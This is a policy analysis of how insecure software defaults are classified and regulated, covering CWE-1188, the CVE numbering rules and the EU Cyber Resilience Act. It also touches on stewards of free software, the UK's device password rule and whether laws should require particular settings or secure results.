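MITRE keeps both the CVE catalogue and the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of the general types of mistake behind vulnerabilities. *CWE-1188* covers products that start with an insecure default which an installer, administrator or maintainer is supposed to change. According to the entry, developers often leave a product open to make it easy to use at first, assuming that an administrator can or should tighten it later.

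That definition fits Ray's missing login better than PyTorch's old file loader, because nobody installs or administers a call to `torch.load`. Security organisations usually file pickle problems under a different CWE number, the one for loading untrusted data, so counts of CWE-1188 miss some insecure defaults. CIRCL's *CWE-1188*, from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists 404 vulnerabilities, while Exploit Intel's *CWE-1188* lists 288. Both counts are tiny shares of a catalogue with hundreds of thousands of entries, but many insecure defaults never get an entry.

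The classification also doesn't indicate how serious a flaw is. NVD records a severity of 7.6 out of 10 for the old default in the MCP TypeScript kit, while VulnCheck gave Ray's default a 9.3. Attacking the MCP kit required a victim to visit a malicious page, but attacking Ray required only network access.

### When a default counts as a vulnerability

The CVE programme authorises several kinds of organisation to issue CVE numbers, including software suppliers, researchers and government response teams. In 2025 the CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.1.0* dealt with defaults in one sentence, which advised these organisations to treat insecure ones as vulnerabilities. It didn't explain what made a default insecure. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, keep that principle and add some tests:

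| Kind of setting | Is it a vulnerability? |
|---|---|
| A default with surprising or poorly documented effects on security | It should count |
| A default that lets an attacker exploit the product directly | It should count |
| A default that the supplier calls a vulnerability, or changes to fix one | It should count |
| A default that is consistently well documented and widely known | The organisation may decide that it doesn't count |
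| A well-documented setting that an authorised user changed from the default | It shouldn't count |

One default can fit several rows. A server that runs commands for anyone who connects can be exploited directly, but its developers may have documented this behaviour for years, as Ray's did. Under the rules, the organisation issuing the number decides such cases, and should issue one if it can't reach a clear decision. The rules don't apply retroactively, so they don't settle the earlier disputes over Ray.

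The exception for well-documented defaults makes some sense for a catalogue meant to tell people about dangers, since an entry adds little if everyone already knows about the danger. But it is a poor test of whether a default is safe. PyYAML's documentation had a bold warning about `load` from the start, and the function still exposed people who hadn't read the warning. The exception could also encourage a supplier to improve the warning instead of the default.

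Suppliers can't veto a CVE number, though. A supplier that issues CVE numbers usually gets the first chance to decide whether a flaw in its own product should have one, but if the flaw is already public and the supplier refuses to act or doesn't answer within 72 hours, the decision passes to a higher body in the programme. An organisation also can't refuse a number solely because the product uses AI.

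A default can also become a vulnerability without anyone changing it, because the rules take into account changes in computing power and attitudes. They give unencrypted network protocols as an example, and loading strangers' pickle files could be another.

### What a CVE number sets in motion

Once a flaw has a CVE number, security scanners can flag every project that uses an affected version, and a supplier's customers may then ask when the fix will arrive. If attackers use the flaw, CISA can add it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities and set federal agencies a deadline, as it did for Ray's browser flaw, with a deadline of three days. Exploit Intel marks one CWE-1188 entry as on that list, for Unitronics industrial control software that came with a default administrator password.

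Without a CVE entry, maintainers hear complaints mostly from people whose code would break under a stricter default. An entry also brings in security teams who want the stricter default. Their influence is limited, since customers of the security company Snyk left most fixable vulnerabilities open.

A CVE entry may also record a change that the developers were making anyway. In 2025 the developers of Misskey, a social media platform, added an option to stop attackers from getting around its limit on login attempts. The option shipped with an insecure default, which they reversed in a test version that December. The CVE entry, listed by CIRCL, already describes the fix, so publishing the entry can't have prompted the change. NumPy is better evidence that a report can change a default, because its developers restricted `np.load` in response to one.

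### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*, known as the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security requirements for hardware and software on the EU market. The main requirements, as reproduced by the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, include that a product must come with "a secure by default configuration" and without known exploitable vulnerabilities. A CVE entry about a default could therefore count against the manufacturer under both requirements. Manufacturers apply the requirements based on their own assessment of the product's risks.

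Tailor-made products can be an exception. According to a compliance guide from Sorena, a vendor, which draws on the European Commission's published answers, the manufacturer must fit the product to a particular purpose for a particular business customer, and the two must explicitly agree on different terms. They can vary only two requirements, the secure default and free security updates. A company couldn't use the exception to sell the same open server to everyone.

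The Act has been in force since December 2024. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, manufacturers have had to report certain security problems since 11 September 2026, and the main obligations, which include secure defaults, apply from 11 December 2027. The Act therefore did not yet require any of the default changes described so far, although some companies may be preparing early.

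Industry has asked for more time. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026) called for the Act's dates to depend on when the harmonised standards are ready. These technical standards describe in detail how to meet the requirements, and a product that follows one is legally presumed to comply. In July the Commission published a draft that would give the standards' writers two more months to meet their 2026 deadlines, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026). As of mid-September, the EU's official journal hadn't listed any of the standards, according to Fermigier's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), and the Act's dates hadn't changed.

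The reporting duty can already apply to an insecure default if attackers are exploiting it. The manufacturer must send a warning within 24 hours of learning of the attacks, more detail within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a flaw in a third-party component must be reported only if attackers have exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. A company whose app contains an old copy of PyTorch but never uses it to load a model file would probably have nothing to report.

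### Who has to make the default secure

Much of the software in this history is free, and the Act treats free software leniently. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises the Commission's guidance from July, which isn't legally binding. The table applies it to an imaginary AI framework:

| Version of the framework | Likely position | Does the secure-default rule apply? |
|---|---|---|
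| Free, published by an individual | Outside the Act | No |
| Free, supported by a foundation for commercial use | The foundation is a "steward" | No, the foundation has lighter duties |
| Paid edition that users install | The seller is a manufacturer | Yes |
| Hosted version that users reach through a browser | Usually outside the Act | No |
| Paid program that users install but that needs the seller's own servers to work | The seller is a manufacturer, and the servers are part of the product | Yes |
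| Another company's paid app with the free framework inside | The app's seller is a manufacturer | Yes, for the app |

A steward is an organisation that gives lasting support to free software intended for commercial use. According to *Cyber Resilience Act*, by the IT company noze, a steward must have a documented security policy, handle vulnerabilities and cooperate with the authorities. Stewards face no fines. A foundation could therefore keep an insecure default in a free framework without breaking the rule that binds a company selling the same code.

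Companies that both sell software and give it away are harder to classify. The guidance lets a company be the manufacturer of its paid edition and the steward of its free one. But Fermigier points out that the English text of the Act defines a steward as someone "other than a manufacturer", which seems to rule out holding both roles, while the French text can be read as ruling this out only for the same product. Free software can also count as commercial if its publisher uses it to make money from other products or services. A company that gives away a framework to attract customers to its hosted version might fall under that rule, but one that only sells optional support would not.

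The last row of the table matters most for libraries such as PyTorch. A company that sells an app must check its free components with care and make the whole app secure, but it isn't responsible for whether each component complies. If a library's default is unsafe, the company can set the safe option in its own code, and it must report any vulnerability it finds to the library's maintainers. The duty falls on a business that earns money from the product and can afford the work, so it doesn't help a researcher who downloads the free library directly.

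Old products may keep old defaults for a while. Orrick explains that further downloads of the same version don't count as placing a new product on the market, and a later version counts only if it is a "substantial modification", such as one that significantly changes the product's security risks. In effect, products already on sale are exempt with no general end date, although the reporting duty still covers them.

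Many of the people affected may not know about these rules. Muncaster (2026), in *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act*, attributes the two-thirds figure to OpenSSF, a foundation that works on open-source software security.

The Cyber Resilience Act's influence on AI tools could grow through the EU's AI Act. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement* records an amendment, applicable since 2 August 2026, that aligns the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement with the Cyber Resilience Act.

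### Voluntary promises and the UK's password rule

CISA's secure-by-design guidance, which advises replacing hardening guides with loosening guides, has no legal force. In May 2024 the agency added a voluntary pledge, whose signatories promised to work towards seven goals within a year, including reducing the use of default passwords. A company that signs and does little risks only embarrassment, and companies that sign may already have been improving, so the number of signatures is weak evidence that the pledge changed any defaults.

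The UK's rule is narrower and compulsory. Since 29 April 2024, manufacturers of consumer smart devices have had to give each device its own password or let the user set one. An inspector can test this by buying two identical cameras and checking whether they share a default password.

Even perfect compliance wouldn't show that the rule had reduced harm. The rule applies to new devices, and people keep old ones. If households replaced a fifth of these each year, about half would still be in use after three years. Attackers might also switch to devices with unpatched software. A good study would count break-ins as well as passwords. It would compare devices sold just before the deadline with those sold just after, and preferably also with the same models in a country without the rule.

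### Requiring a setting or a result

A rule about defaults can make today's idea of safety hard to change. Suppose a government had required in 2025 that coding agents ask a person before every command, which many security experts would have considered cautious. A year later, in Anthropic's own experiment, a classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did. The law would still have required Anthropic to keep the approval prompts.

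The Cyber Resilience Act avoids this problem by requiring a secure result without prescribing a particular setting. A manufacturer could replace prompts with a classifier or a sandbox if its risk assessment supported the change. Under the guidance, the manufacturer can't justify a risk by its own tolerance for danger or by the cost of removing it. If a requirement would prevent a product from working with others as the law demands, the manufacturer can document the conflict and protect users in another way. The need to keep a customer's old scripts working probably wouldn't qualify for this exception.

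However, an open requirement is harder to enforce. Comparing two cameras takes minutes, but judging whether an agent's default is secure may take an experiment like Anthropic's, which the company designed itself. A manufacturer could also argue, as Anyscale once did, that its default is secure as long as customers keep the product on a trusted network.

The harmonised standards should make the EU's requirement easier to check, but they could also cause unsafe defaults to persist again. If a standard names a particular setting, following it will be the easiest way to show compliance, and manufacturers may keep that setting after a better one appears. They could use the better one, but they would have to prove it was secure without relying on the standard.
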